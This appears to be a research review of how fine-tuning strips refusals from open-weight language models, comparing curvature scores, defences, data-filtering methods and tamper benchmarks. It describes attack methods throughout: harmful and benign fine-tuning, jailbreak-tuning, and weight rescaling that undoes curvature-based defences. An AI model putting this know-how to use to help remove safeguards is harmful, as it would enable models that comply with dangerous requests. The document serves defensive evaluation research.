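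They then fine-tuned protected models on only harmful data, as an attacker who has the weights could. The table gives the percentage of answers that were harmful for BECON and two older defences, RepNoise and TAR.

| Passes over the data | BECON | RepNoise | TAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.0% | 13.0% | 42.6% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 16.3% | 50.6% |
| 20 | 27.5% | 15.7% | 54.5% |
| 50 | 50.2% | 43.4% | 55.1% |
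| 100 | 52.5% | 55.8% | 54.9% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. BECON and RepNoise also swap ranks twice, so even a perfect forecast of their order after ten passes would be wrong after twenty. BECON needs samples of harmful data, so its protection may weaken if the attacker's data are very different.

### One function, many curvatures

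All of these measures depend on the values of the weights, and rescaling neighbouring layers can change those values without changing the model's behaviour. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed that, in a common type of network, such rescaling can make the largest curvature arbitrarily large. They used this to argue against the theory that networks in flat regions of the loss do better on new data.

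A model with two weights, a and b, that multiplies its input by ab can have different curvature while computing the same function. With loss ½(ab − 1)², the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give ab = 1 and a loss of zero. The largest curvature at such a point, L, is a² + b², which is 2 for the first setting and 100.01 for the second. The largest stable learning rate, 2/L, therefore falls from 1 to about 0.02.

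Language models allow similar changes. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of them, attention depends on the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, so doubling one and halving the other leaves every prediction unchanged (Kim, 2026, *Same Function, Different Trajectory*). SpecDef shows that such changes can be large, so a developer could greatly change a model's curvature score without changing any of its answers.

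### How far layer normalisation helps VISAGE

Peng and colleagues normalise their random directions to remove this effect of scale. Normalising removes it completely in the two-weight model, where noise of up to 10% in each weight gives a product between 0.81 and 1.21 whether the weights start at (1, 1) or (10, 0.1). It should also work when somebody rescales a whole query matrix and its key matrix, if the code treats each matrix as a separate layer.

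Uneven rescaling is harder to remove. Attention has several parallel heads, and *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that each can be rescaled by its own factor, even in Llama-style models. Suppose a model has 32 equally large heads, and somebody multiplies one head's query weights by 100 and divides its key weights by 100. The norm of the query matrix grows almost 18-fold, so VISAGE would add almost 18 times as much noise to the query weights of the other 31 heads. The norm of the key matrix hardly changes, so the shrunken key weights would get nearly 100 times as much noise as before, relative to their new size. Judging from the formula, the score would probably fall although the model behaves identically, but only an experiment could show how far the score would move.

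Peng and colleagues cite *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) for their normalisation, but that paper recommends a finer version, which scales the noise separately for each filter (roughly, the weights that feed one unit). In its experiments, flatness measured this way tracked errors on new data better than flatness measured with whole-layer scaling. Finer scaling would probably help VISAGE too, but it wouldn't account for every symmetry, meaning a change to the weights that leaves the model's output the same. For example, according to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), one can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between an attention head's value and output matrices. If the inserted matrix is a rotation, Gaussian noise has the same average effect as before, but if it stretches some directions and squeezes others, the effect can change. In *Hide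 & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) attribute the failure of existing flatness measures on transformers to such symmetries, and propose a measure that treats all equivalent settings of the weights as one point.

The problem can arise even if a developer never rescales anything on purpose. Kim found that during the ordinary pretraining of Pythia 410M, the norms of paired query and key matrices drifted apart by a factor of up to about 6. Kim corrects this by rescaling each pair so that both matrices have the same norm, which gives every rescaled version of a pair the same form. Doing this for each head before computing VISAGE should remove the distortion in the 32-head example, but not the distortion caused by more general invertible matrices.

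### Should a score ignore rescaling?

A good measure of how well a model handles new inputs has to ignore rescaling of the weights that leaves the outputs unchanged. This requirement doesn't apply to fine-tuning, because such rescaling can still affect training. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the ordinary Hessian, which changes with rescaling, governs training by stochastic gradient descent.

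In the two-weight model, if Adam's first step lowers both weights by the learning rate, say 0.01, the product falls from 1 to 0.98 when the weights start at (1, 1), but to 0.90 when they start at (10, 0.1). Kim proves that no standard optimiser keeps two such versions equivalent if both use the same learning rate.

Kim also rescaled the paired matrices of a language model with 124 million weights, which changed its validation loss by less than 0.0001. After 5,000 more training steps, the rescaled model's perplexity averaged 24.6 over seven seeds, compared with 20.8 for the original. The experiment involved ordinary text and no refusals, but there is no obvious reason why harmful fine-tuning would be different.

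Because of its normalisation, VISAGE gives the same score to two versions of a model that differ only by rescaling whole matrices, even though one may lose its refusals sooner under the same training settings. A curvature measure could detect that difference, which is relevant if most users run a standard script on the weights as released. A determined attacker can rewrite the weights into an equivalent version before training, so for that case a developer would want to know how fast the most vulnerable equivalent version loses its refusals.

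### What an informed attacker can undo

Rosati and colleagues prove that this weakness applies to their own defence and to a broad class of others. An attacker with enough knowledge can restore fast training using an amount of computation that grows linearly with the size of the model. They also prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that only changes to the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit, so any other method of raising it without limit would have the same weakness.

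One experiment applied the defence to every layer of a model with 360 million weights. To restore fast training, an attacker needed a model about four times as large. Making the defence 100 times stronger raised this to about ten times as large, only a 2.5-fold increase. Because the defended model was so small, even the larger size is modest.

Rosati and colleagues extend their conclusion to any method that works by making harmful training take longer, which goes somewhat beyond the theorems. Besides raising curvature, a defender could try to trap the model in a poor local minimum or start it farther from the harmful weights. Rosati and colleagues reject both options without a proof, citing earlier research that found them impractical or ineffective. The theorems don't clearly cover plateaus either, since plateaus slow training through small gradients. In the tests of BECON, however, the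 attacker could get past the plateau without special knowledge, by making more passes over the data or raising the learning rate.

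## How much the fine-tuning data changes the outcome for one model

Random perturbations and curvature measures give each model one number, whatever data people later train it on. Experiments that keep the model fixed and change only the data suggest that its safety after fine-tuning varies with the data, so ignoring the data could make predictions much less accurate. In one experiment, swapping 100 of the 1,100 training examples raised the attack success rate from 16% to 98%.

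### Where different datasets push the weights

One way to compare datasets is to fine-tune a model on each, draw a straight line from the old weights to the new ones, and test models along that line. Chen and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B in *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They rescaled every direction to the typical length of their random noise:

δ = √n × (θ₁ − θ₀) / ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖

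where θ₀ and θ₁ are the weights before and after fine-tuning and n is the number of weights. They then moved from θ₀ along δ and tested refusals (on AdvBench), general knowledge, mathematics and coding. Because all the directions have the same length, the results show which directions are dangerous, but not how far a real fine-tuning run would go.

Safety held up about as well along the direction of Qwen's official version for very long texts as along a random direction. The basin was narrower and its walls were steeper along the direction of one pass over Alpaca. Refusals collapsed quickly along the direction of ten training steps on harmful AdvBench examples, while knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed intact. Chen and colleagues attribute this collapse to the model having learned to open its answers with "Sure, here is".

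They also searched for the most damaging δ of the same length by repeatedly adjusting it to increase the loss. In a Llama, a Qwen and a Mistral model, even the shortest move they tested in this direction destroyed every ability. They conclude that harmful fine-tuning moves nearly along such worst-case directions. This seems overstated, because the AdvBench direction damaged only refusals. An attacker would much prefer the AdvBench direction, since it leaves the model working.

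Chen and colleagues are 99% confident that at a noise level of 0.01, more than 90% of random directions leave Qwen's AdvBench score unchanged. This is only weak evidence about fine-tuning, which doesn't change the model in a random direction. The comparison between datasets is also limited, since it covers one model and one run for each kind of data. Qwen's own developers made the long-text version, and they probably took care to preserve refusals. Their data is also more like the original training data than most users' data will be.

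*AsFT* uses a different reference, the alignment direction, which runs from the weights of a pretrained model to those of its aligned version. It measures how far the weights of three aligned models can move along this direction, and along the direction of harmful fine-tuning, before safety crosses a threshold.

| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
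| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The researchers call this shape a narrow safety basin. Gemma tolerates more than twice as much change as Llama along the alignment direction, but less than half as much as Llama along the harmful direction. Lengths in different models may not be strictly comparable, but if they are, which model is sturdier depends on the direction of the change.

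Being perpendicular to the alignment direction can't be what makes a direction harmful. *AsFT* infers that perpendicular changes are the dangerous ones because the harmful direction is almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with a cosine of about 0.0006. But random directions are nearly perpendicular too (their cosine in the same comparison was about 0.0085), and models tolerate random changes well. The safe range is narrow along the harmful directions *AsFT* measured, but not along every direction perpendicular to alignment.

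Neither experiment follows a model during training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, did so for Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly. They first made a danger direction by fine-tuning the model on harmful answers, and a safety direction by training it to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. At each step t of the Dolly run, they measured how far the weights had moved along each direction V:

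p(t) = ⟨θₜ − θ₀, V⟩ / ‖V‖

The model moved further along the danger direction throughout the run, while its movement along the safety direction stayed near zero. Some of this drift may occur in any training on fixed answers, because Wang and colleagues used that kind of training to produce the danger direction and a different kind to produce the safety direction.

As the weights moved the first 6 units along the danger direction, a safety score from a reward model (a model that rates answers) fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. One would expect this if the model started inside a basin and benign training carried it past its edge.

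### Changing the data and keeping the model

*AsFT* also fine-tuned models with LoRA on 1,000 examples, 900 from an ordinary task and 100 harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning with no defence, so that the effect of the data can be compared with that of the model.

| What varied | What stayed the same | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary task | Llama-2-7B, same source of harmful examples | News topics 17.6%, general instructions 20.4%, film reviews 48.0%, school mathematics 56.0% |
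| Source of the harmful examples | Llama-2-7B, news topics | HarmBench 5.2%, AdvBench 11.2%, LAT-Harmful 17.6%, BeaverTails 37.2% |
| Model | News topics, LAT-Harmful | Llama-2-7B 17.6%, Gemma-2-9B 32.0%, Qwen-2-7B 49.2%, Llama-3-8B 73.6% |

Results differed by 56 points between models, 38 between ordinary tasks and 32 between sources of harmful examples. The choice of model mattered most, but a developer who knew only the model would still have been very unsure of the outcome. The effect of the ordinary task is the most surprising, because the datasets compared were all 90% harmless and took their harmful examples from the same source.

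In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found an even larger effect from changing the harmful part of the data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, using the same training settings each time. The model's ASR rose from 4% to 98% when the harmful examples were direct answers to harmful questions, taken from LAT-Harmful. It rose only to 16% when they came from Anthropic's red-teaming data, which record people's attempts to provoke a chatbot.

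Hu and colleagues got an ASR between 96% and 99% from all four models they tried with the LAT-Harmful examples. With the same examples, they also got an ASR in that range from Llama-3.1-8B for each of four other ordinary tasks. The four models' results are too close together for any score to usefully rank the models for that attack.

### A hundred benign examples

The outcome varies a great deal even when the data contain nothing harmful. *When Safety Routing Breaks* fine-tunes six models on 100 examples from Alpaca or Dolly. The models are Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as released, plus two versions of each that were first trained on 256 or about 10,000 extra refusals. The paper measures the ASR with the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues compiled from usage policies. The figures are averages of two runs, and the first two columns after the starting value come from training all the weights.

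| Model | Before | After Alpaca | After Dolly | After Alpaca, with LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 66.9% | 2.4% |
| Llama, 256 refusals | 0% | 85.7% | 71.0% | 24.5% |
| Llama, 10,000 refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 64.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 73.6% | 4.5% |
| Qwen, 256 refusals | 0% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen, 10,000 refusals | 0% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 2.5% |

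A developer who judged these models by their starting ASR would have badly misjudged their safety after fine-tuning. Training on 256 refusals lowered the starting ASR to zero in two versions, but when users trained all the weights on Alpaca or Dolly, both ended up less safe than the released model. A better pre-release score should catch this failure, and at least within the Llama family it could have, because the three versions finish in the same order on both datasets.

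Which model family is safer after fine-tuning depends on the data. Llama as released was less safe than Qwen after fine-tuning on Alpaca but safer after fine-tuning on Dolly, and the two versions with 256 refusals also reversed order. Across all six models, the rank correlation between the Alpaca and Dolly results is 0.26, so a score that predicted the Alpaca order perfectly would predict the Dolly order poorly.

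The training method matters just as much. When models are fine-tuned on the same 100 Alpaca examples, their rankings under full fine-tuning and LoRA have a correlation of −0.09, so one ranking would not help predict the other. Two runs per model are too few to settle the exact rankings, but the results are far enough apart that chance is unlikely to explain all the changes in rank.

The high figures come from training that also damaged the model's general ability. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples lowered the released Llama's MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%, and 5,000 examples lowered it to 28.0%, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Few users would keep a model in that state. LoRA on 100 examples left the MMLU score at 68.2% and the ASR at 2.4%, but the ASR rose to 44.8% with 5,000 examples.

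Choosing the benign examples carefully helps a little. One test used the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data. For the Llama version with 256 refusals, the ASR was 54.2% after training on these and 83.0% after training on 100 random ones. A second selection method lowered the ASR for two of the three Llama versions but raised it from 63.4% to 70.6% for the one with 10,000 refusals. So examples with gradients like those of harmful data increase the damage, but a model can lose most of its refusals without them.

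These experiments also provide evidence about using the Fisher matrix as a score. The extra alignment training lowered its largest eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers, which should have made the model much more resistant to fine-tuning. Yet after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the ASR was 59.6% for the version trained on 10,000 refusals, compared with 75.4% for the released Llama. One likely reason is that the researchers computed the matrix from gradients on refusals. A model that already gives refusals a probability near 1 has tiny gradients on them, so its loss looks flat however easily fine-tuning could change the model. After the 100 examples, the eigenvalue in one part of the last layer had grown 11-fold, which nobody could have seen in the released model.

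### When the order of models holds

Other results are more favorable to task-agnostic scores. *DataShield* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four models on the full Alpaca dataset and on six reduced versions, each made by a different method of removing examples. With the full dataset, the ASR was 24.2% for Gemma 3, 32.1% for Qwen 3, 44.1% for Gemma 2 and 62.0% for Phi-3. The best method reduced these figures to between 8.8% and 17.2%, but the models ranked in the same order by ASR for every version of the data.

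A stable order is less surprising here than it would be across unrelated tasks, because these four models differ by almost 38 points on the full dataset and all seven datasets come from Alpaca. A good task-agnostic score could probably separate models that are far apart, but the order of models that are close will probably depend on the fine-tuning data.

The effect of fine-tuning a model on a dataset can be hard to predict from the model or the dataset alone. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets. An AI judge rated the models' answers to 520 AdvBench requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

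| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 random mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples most like harmful data | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
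| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Of the three plainly benign datasets, mathematics problems damaged Qwen's safety the most but, under full fine-tuning, damaged Llama's the least. In the *AsFT* experiments, mathematics was the most damaging ordinary task for Llama 2. With LoRA, two of the benign datasets left Llama's harmfulness unchanged, although Springer and colleagues conclude that all fine-tuning increases harmfulness.

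### The Overlap Score

Springer and colleagues wanted to know whether the geometry of a model's weights explains which datasets do the most damage. Their Overlap Score starts from their approximation for the damage, ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher matrix. For each weight matrix, they list the entries of its change ΔW as one long vector, vec(ΔW), compress it to 4,096 numbers with a random matrix R, and compute

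OS = (R vec(ΔW))ᵀ F (R vec(ΔW))

with F compressed in the same way. The score is high if fine-tuning moved the weights far, or moved them in directions to which refusals are sensitive. With a sensitivity of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, a change of 0.1 in the first and a change of 1 in the second both score 1.

Under full fine-tuning, the score separated the harmful, medical and financial datasets from the three benign ones. It did not separate the benign datasets from the 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful data, although those examples did nearly as much damage as the bad advice. Springer and colleagues suggest that the random compression added noise, or that Alpaca is too varied. The score grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so it may have separated the datasets partly because some moved the weights further than others. Comparing the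 score with plain distance would show how much the Fisher matrix adds.

With LoRA, the score no longer tracked harmfulness clearly, which is a serious gap because so many users train this way. Springer and colleagues suspect that low-rank training adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, making the original Fisher matrix a poor guide. They also think LoRA may increase the importance of curvature, which the score leaves out.

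They recommend the score for assessing risk before deployment and say it needs only the fine-tuning dataset and a Fisher matrix computed in advance. But the formula contains ΔW, which exists only once somebody has fine-tuned the model. By then, it would be simpler to send the model some harmful requests and count the refusals. The score is more useful for explaining why some datasets do more damage than for predicting the damage.

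### Scoring single examples

To forecast harm before training, one can ask what a single training step on each example would do to safety. Hu and colleagues define the harm of an example x as the difference in final safety between a model trained without it and a model trained with it. Measuring this directly would take a separate training run for every example, so they approximate it. If S is a safety score with gradient ∇S, and the optimiser moves the weights by −ηg when it trains on x, then

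S(θ − ηg) ≈ S(θ) − η (g · ∇S)

and the step lowers safety by about η (g · ∇S). The learning rate η is the same for every example, so they leave it out and use g · ∇S as the score, calculated at the original weights.

A count of refusals has no gradient, so S must be a smoother measure. Hu and colleagues give the model one harmful request and define S as its score for beginning the answer with "I", as in "I can't help", minus its score for beginning with "Sure". They found that one request was enough. Scoring a whole dataset takes about as long as one pass of training. The method then fits one or two bell curves to the scores and removes the examples whose scores are too far towards the harmful end.

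Filtering reduced the ASR from 98% to 1% for the LAT-Harmful mixture and from 16% to 6% for the red-teaming mixture. It also worked on harmless-looking "obedient agent" examples like those of Qi and colleagues, which gave an average ASR of 75% without filtering. OpenAI's moderation tool reduced that to 29%, and the gradient score reduced it to 1%. The gradient score did better because it measures an example's effect on the model and ignores how the example looks.

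The gradient score reflects only the first training step, so it could miss examples that become harmful later, once the weights have changed. If Springer and colleagues are right about how benign training damages safety, this could be a weakness for large benign datasets. The evidence for the filter comes mostly from mixtures that include clearly harmful data.

Wang and colleagues score each example by whether its training step points towards their danger direction or their safety direction:

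SQSD = Σₘ ⟨ΔWₘ / ‖ΔWₘ‖, V_danger,ₘ − V_safety,ₘ⟩

where ΔWₘ is the step for weight matrix m and both directions have length 1. Dividing by the length of the step corrects a bias, because examples with short answers otherwise get high scores even when they do little harm. The price is two extra training runs to find the directions.

Both scores use gradients from a particular model. Wu and colleagues tried to find a measure of the data that carries over to other models. They took three aligned models and recorded how each represents harmful requests followed by safe answers, and the same requests followed by unsafe ones. For each model, they found the main directions of the safe and the unsafe representations. If h is the model's representation of a training example and U is a matrix whose columns are such directions, the fraction of h that lies along them is

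φ(h, U) = ‖UUᵀh‖² / ‖h‖²

An example's risk is φ for the unsafe directions minus φ for the safe ones, averaged over the three models. It lies between −1 and 1.

None of the four models whose order stayed the same on Alpaca was used to compute this risk. Removing the riskiest examples lowered Phi-3's ASR from 62.0% to 17.2%, whereas removing examples at random lowered it only to 59.1%. General ability fell by half a point or less in all four models. So part of the danger comes from the data and carries over from one model to another. The steady order of the four models suggests that another part comes from the model, so an accurate forecast would need to account for both.

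Only someone who has the fine-tuning data can compute these scores, which rules out the publisher of an open-weight model.

### Does similar data do more harm?

A simpler approach is to compare datasets directly, without gradients or a Fisher matrix. Researchers disagree about which kind of similarity matters. Wang and colleagues cite Hsiung and colleagues, who attribute the loss of safety to similarity between the fine-tuning data and the data used for alignment. But Springer and colleagues cite a paper by Hsiung's group as evidence that natural measures of similarity predict this loss poorly.

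The experiments with Qwen2.5-7B suggest that fine-tuning data does harm by differing from the model's original training data, since Alpaca did more harm than the developers' own further training. Fraser and colleagues tested a related idea in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They had a Llama model with one billion weights answer the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. This made the model far less harmful than fine-tuning it on the answers supplied with the datasets. With the Dolly questions, the model was slightly safer after one pass than before fine-tuning, but a little less safe by the end.

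The questions and the training procedure were the same, so the difference must come from the answers. This is some of the best evidence that the damage comes from the data and not just from changing the weights. It also implies that a dataset's risk depends on the model, because answers that one model would have written anyway may be new to another. That could be why the mathematics problems weakened Qwen's safety training so much more than Llama's, though nobody has tested this. Fraser and colleagues also mention earlier research that found lists, bullet points and mathematical formats especially damaging, which fits the results for Qwen and Llama 2 but not for Llama-3.2-3B.

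### How repeatable the results are

Even with the model and the data fixed, the outcome varies from run to run, and no score can predict that variation. For example, Fraser and colleagues found a nine-point gap between random seeds.

Some of the variation comes from random sampling of the answers, which can make the same model refuse a request once and comply the next time. One fine-tuned Llama scolded a user who wanted to insult Asian students, then wrote the insults on a second try. When Fraser and colleagues tested each model five times, the results generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. With their 440 test requests and an ASR near 77%, sampling adds a standard deviation of at most two points, so most of the nine-point gap must come from training.

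Results varied more in the "obedient agent" runs by Hu and colleagues, where the ASR had a standard deviation of 11.6 points over five seeds. A defence called Safe LoRA, which adjusts the adapter after training, lowered the average ASR from 75% to 62% but raised the standard deviation to 28.6 points. With that much variation, a single run could have made the defence look very effective or useless.

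This noise puts a ceiling on how well any score can appear to work. Suppose the true ASRs of a group of models have a standard deviation of σ_m, repeated runs of one model have a standard deviation of σ_r, and researchers average k runs for each model. Then even a perfect score would have an expected correlation with the measured results of only about

σ_m / √(σ_m² + σ_r²/k)

This calculation uses σ_m = 10 points, which is close to the spread of the six models after 100 Alpaca examples. If σ_r is 3.9 points, as Fraser and colleagues' widest gap suggests, the ceiling on the correlation is 0.93 with one run per model. If σ_r is 11.6 points, the ceiling is 0.65 with one run per model and 0.89 with five. A weak correlation from single runs may therefore be due to noisy outcomes rather than a bad score.

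Results can differ much more between laboratories than between seeds. *AsFT* and Hu and colleagues both fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on about a thousand examples, including 100 harmful ones that both credit to the same source. *AsFT* reported 17.6% harmful answers, while Hu and colleagues reported 99%. They used different ordinary tasks, learning rates and numbers of passes, and probably judged the answers differently, so we can't tell which of these differences explains the gap. A score that predicts one team's results well could easily fail to predict the other's.

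## What attack benchmarks show about ranking models

Attack benchmarks address this dependence on who does the fine-tuning by searching for the training settings that do the most harm to each model, then ranking the models by the results. Unlike VISAGE, they need fine-tuning data and a great deal of training, but they directly measure what VISAGE tries to predict. In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues found that ordinary models of similar size hardly differ in the worst case, which leaves little basis for ranking them by any score.

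### How TamperBench searches for the worst case

The benchmark covers 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Sixteen are ordinary models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, eight of them only pretrained and eight also aligned. The other five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences.

Each model undergoes nine kinds of tampering. Four fine-tune it on benign or harmful data, either by updating all the weights or by using LoRA. A fifth fine-tunes it on harmful data in French. Three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model on harmful examples that also contain a jailbreak. The last alters the model's internal representations while it answers, without changing its weights.

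For each of the eight fine-tuning attacks, a search program ran 40 trials on each model, using the results of earlier trials to choose settings for later ones, for a total of 6,720 training runs. From each set of 40, Hossain and colleagues kept the trial that produced the most harmful model, among those that lowered the MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%. They used fixed settings for the ninth attack because each run takes seven or eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run.

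They measured harm with StrongREJECT, whose judge rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5. The score for one answer is

(1 − refused) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A detailed and convincing harmful answer scores 1. A refusal scores 0, but so does an answer that complies and is useless. VISAGE, by contrast, counts only refusals.

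### Little worst-case difference left to predict

Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under its most harmful attack. The six undefended models with seven or eight billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Their averages over the malicious attacks were also close, at 0.82 to 0.85.

Differences this small are hard to predict. Suppose the six models' true worst cases have a standard deviation of 0.015, and repeating the whole search would typically shift each result by 0.02. Then even a score that predicted the true worst cases perfectly would have an expected correlation of only about 0.6 with the measured results.

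Refusal rates were even closer. After malicious attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its pretrained version both refused 10% of harmful requests, while Qwen3-8B refused 11% and its pretrained version 10%. These rates are so close that a score predicting them would give almost no basis for ranking the four models.

This makes predictions based on basin width hard to test. In *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen and colleagues found that the safety basins of a Llama and a Qwen model were about as wide as their basins for basic language ability, but a Mistral model's safety basin was much narrower. They suggested that Mistral may lose its safety more easily. *TamperBench* includes a different Mistral model, whose worst-case score of 0.90 is at the top of the range. But its lead is at most 0.04, and the model already gave many harmful answers before tampering.

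The worst case also depends on how much capability loss an attacker would accept. When Hossain and colleagues allowed a loss of 20% on MMLU-Pro instead of 10%, harm rose further, with especially large jumps for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. A different limit could therefore change the models' ranking.

Models can differ more under weaker attacks. The researchers also tried a LoRA attack with few training steps and only 2% harmful data. Tuning the settings of a defence called Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but lowered Llama-3-8B's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Under the full-strength version of the attack, every defended model in this experiment scored at least 0.82.

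### Opposite patterns in Qwen3 and Llama 3

Some differences do show up in averages over the malicious attacks. Hossain and colleagues graded the answers a second time with a smaller judge, which they could run on their own computers. It gave these averages:

| Model | Pretrained only | After alignment training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
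| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3, 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

After tampering, the aligned models were less harmful than the pretrained ones in the Qwen3 family but more harmful in the Llama 3 family. The main judge's scores showed the same directions, mostly with smaller gaps (0.76 against 0.84 for Qwen3-4B). VISAGE would presumably score an aligned model higher than its pretrained version in both families, since the pretrained one has few refusals to lose. That order would be correct only for Qwen3.

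The separate ratings explain much of this. After malicious attacks, Qwen3-4B refused 15% of requests, while its pretrained version refused 9%. Qwen3-4B's harmful answers were also a little less specific and convincing, but under the StrongREJECT formula, the extra refusals account for more than half of the gap. Alignment training therefore left some refusals that tampering did not remove.

With Llama 3, by contrast, the aligned 8B model refused as often as the pretrained one and gave slightly better answers. The aligned 1B model refused less often (12% against 20%), and its answers were more specific. Hossain and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning taught the Llama models to answer requests well, and that this skill survived tampering. Even a perfect forecast of refusals could not have predicted the gap between the two 8B models, because they refused equally often and differed in the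 quality of their answers.

Very small models also appear more robust than they are because they give worse answers. The main judge gave the pretrained Qwen3-0.6B an average score of 0.76 and the pretrained Qwen3-8B an average of 0.84, although the two models refused at similar rates (12% and 10%).

Other measures of harm would probably produce other rankings. Hossain and colleagues compared several measures over 48 combinations of model and attack. Changes in StrongREJECT scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with changes on JailbreakBench, but only 0.54 with changes on the policy-based test from Qi and colleagues. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* reports that two judges disagreed even about the direction of change. With each training pass over Alpaca, one judge found fewer harmful answers from a Llama model with one billion weights, while the other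 found more compliance. The judges agreed more on larger models, perhaps because small ones write less coherent answers.

### Do models become alike once misaligned?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *The Art of (Mis)alignment* that differences between models "largely vanish once misaligned". They fine-tuned four aligned models with seven to nine billion weights on up to 390 harmful examples, using six training methods, and tested them on 1,900 harmful questions. Three AI judges voted on whether each answer was safe.

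Before the attack, Gemma 2 was safe in nearly all ten categories of harm, while Mistral was unsafe in many. After it, the successfully misaligned models were weak in much the same categories. Zhang and colleagues attribute this shared pattern to the fine-tuning data, because the pattern changed when they used other datasets. Testing a released model category by category therefore tells a developer little about where it will be weakest after an attack.

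Overall harm did not fully converge across the models. Gemma 2 resisted every method except one that trains the model to prefer the harmful answer in each pair. The most efficient method made the other three models much less safe with only 13 examples. Ranking Gemma 2 as the most resistant would therefore have been right for most of the methods.

It is unclear how much of this resistance comes from Gemma 2 itself, because Zhang and colleagues did not search for the most harmful training settings for each model, whereas *TamperBench* does. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma 2 model of the same size on ten harmless examples, it complied with all 50 of their test requests. The training settings probably matter a great deal.

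Models differ more clearly after benign fine-tuning. *DataShield* fine-tuned four models on the same Alpaca data and measured ASRs between 24% and 62%. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) also found that plain benign fine-tuning made refusals rarer, particularly in Llama-3.1-8B. A task-agnostic score is therefore most likely to be useful for predicting the effects of fine-tuning by well-meaning users, or by attackers with little data or skill. If a determined attacker has a few hundred harmful examples, an ordinary open-weight model will probably lose nearly all its refusals.

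### Following a model through training

A search for the worst case also hides how quickly each model becomes harmful, because the number of training steps is one of the settings it varies. Two models get the same score if they become equally harmful, even if one takes 20 steps and the other takes 1,000.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, test each model every 100 steps during an attack of 500 steps. At step t, they calculate a tamper resistance score

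TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t)

and add it up over the whole run of T steps to get the tamper resistance integral:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt

Both factors lie between 0 and 1, and multiplying them gives a low score to a model that is safe only because it no longer works. TRI multiplies the factors before averaging over the run. A model that was safe but useless for the first half of the run, then useful but unsafe for the second, would therefore have a TRI of zero, even though each factor would average 0.5.

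Suppose models A and B both have a capability of 0.6 throughout. Safety falls from 0.7 to 0.3 in both, but A's drop comes between steps 400 and 500 and B's between steps 0 and 100. The TRS is 0.42 before the drop and 0.18 after it. Joining the measurements with straight lines gives an area of 4 × 42 + 30 = 198 for A and 30 + 4 × 18 = 102 for B. Testing only at the beginning and end would show no difference between them. Dahlgren and Muhamed's published TRIs are all below 1, so they must have divided the area by the number of steps, which would give 0.396 for A and 0.204 for B.

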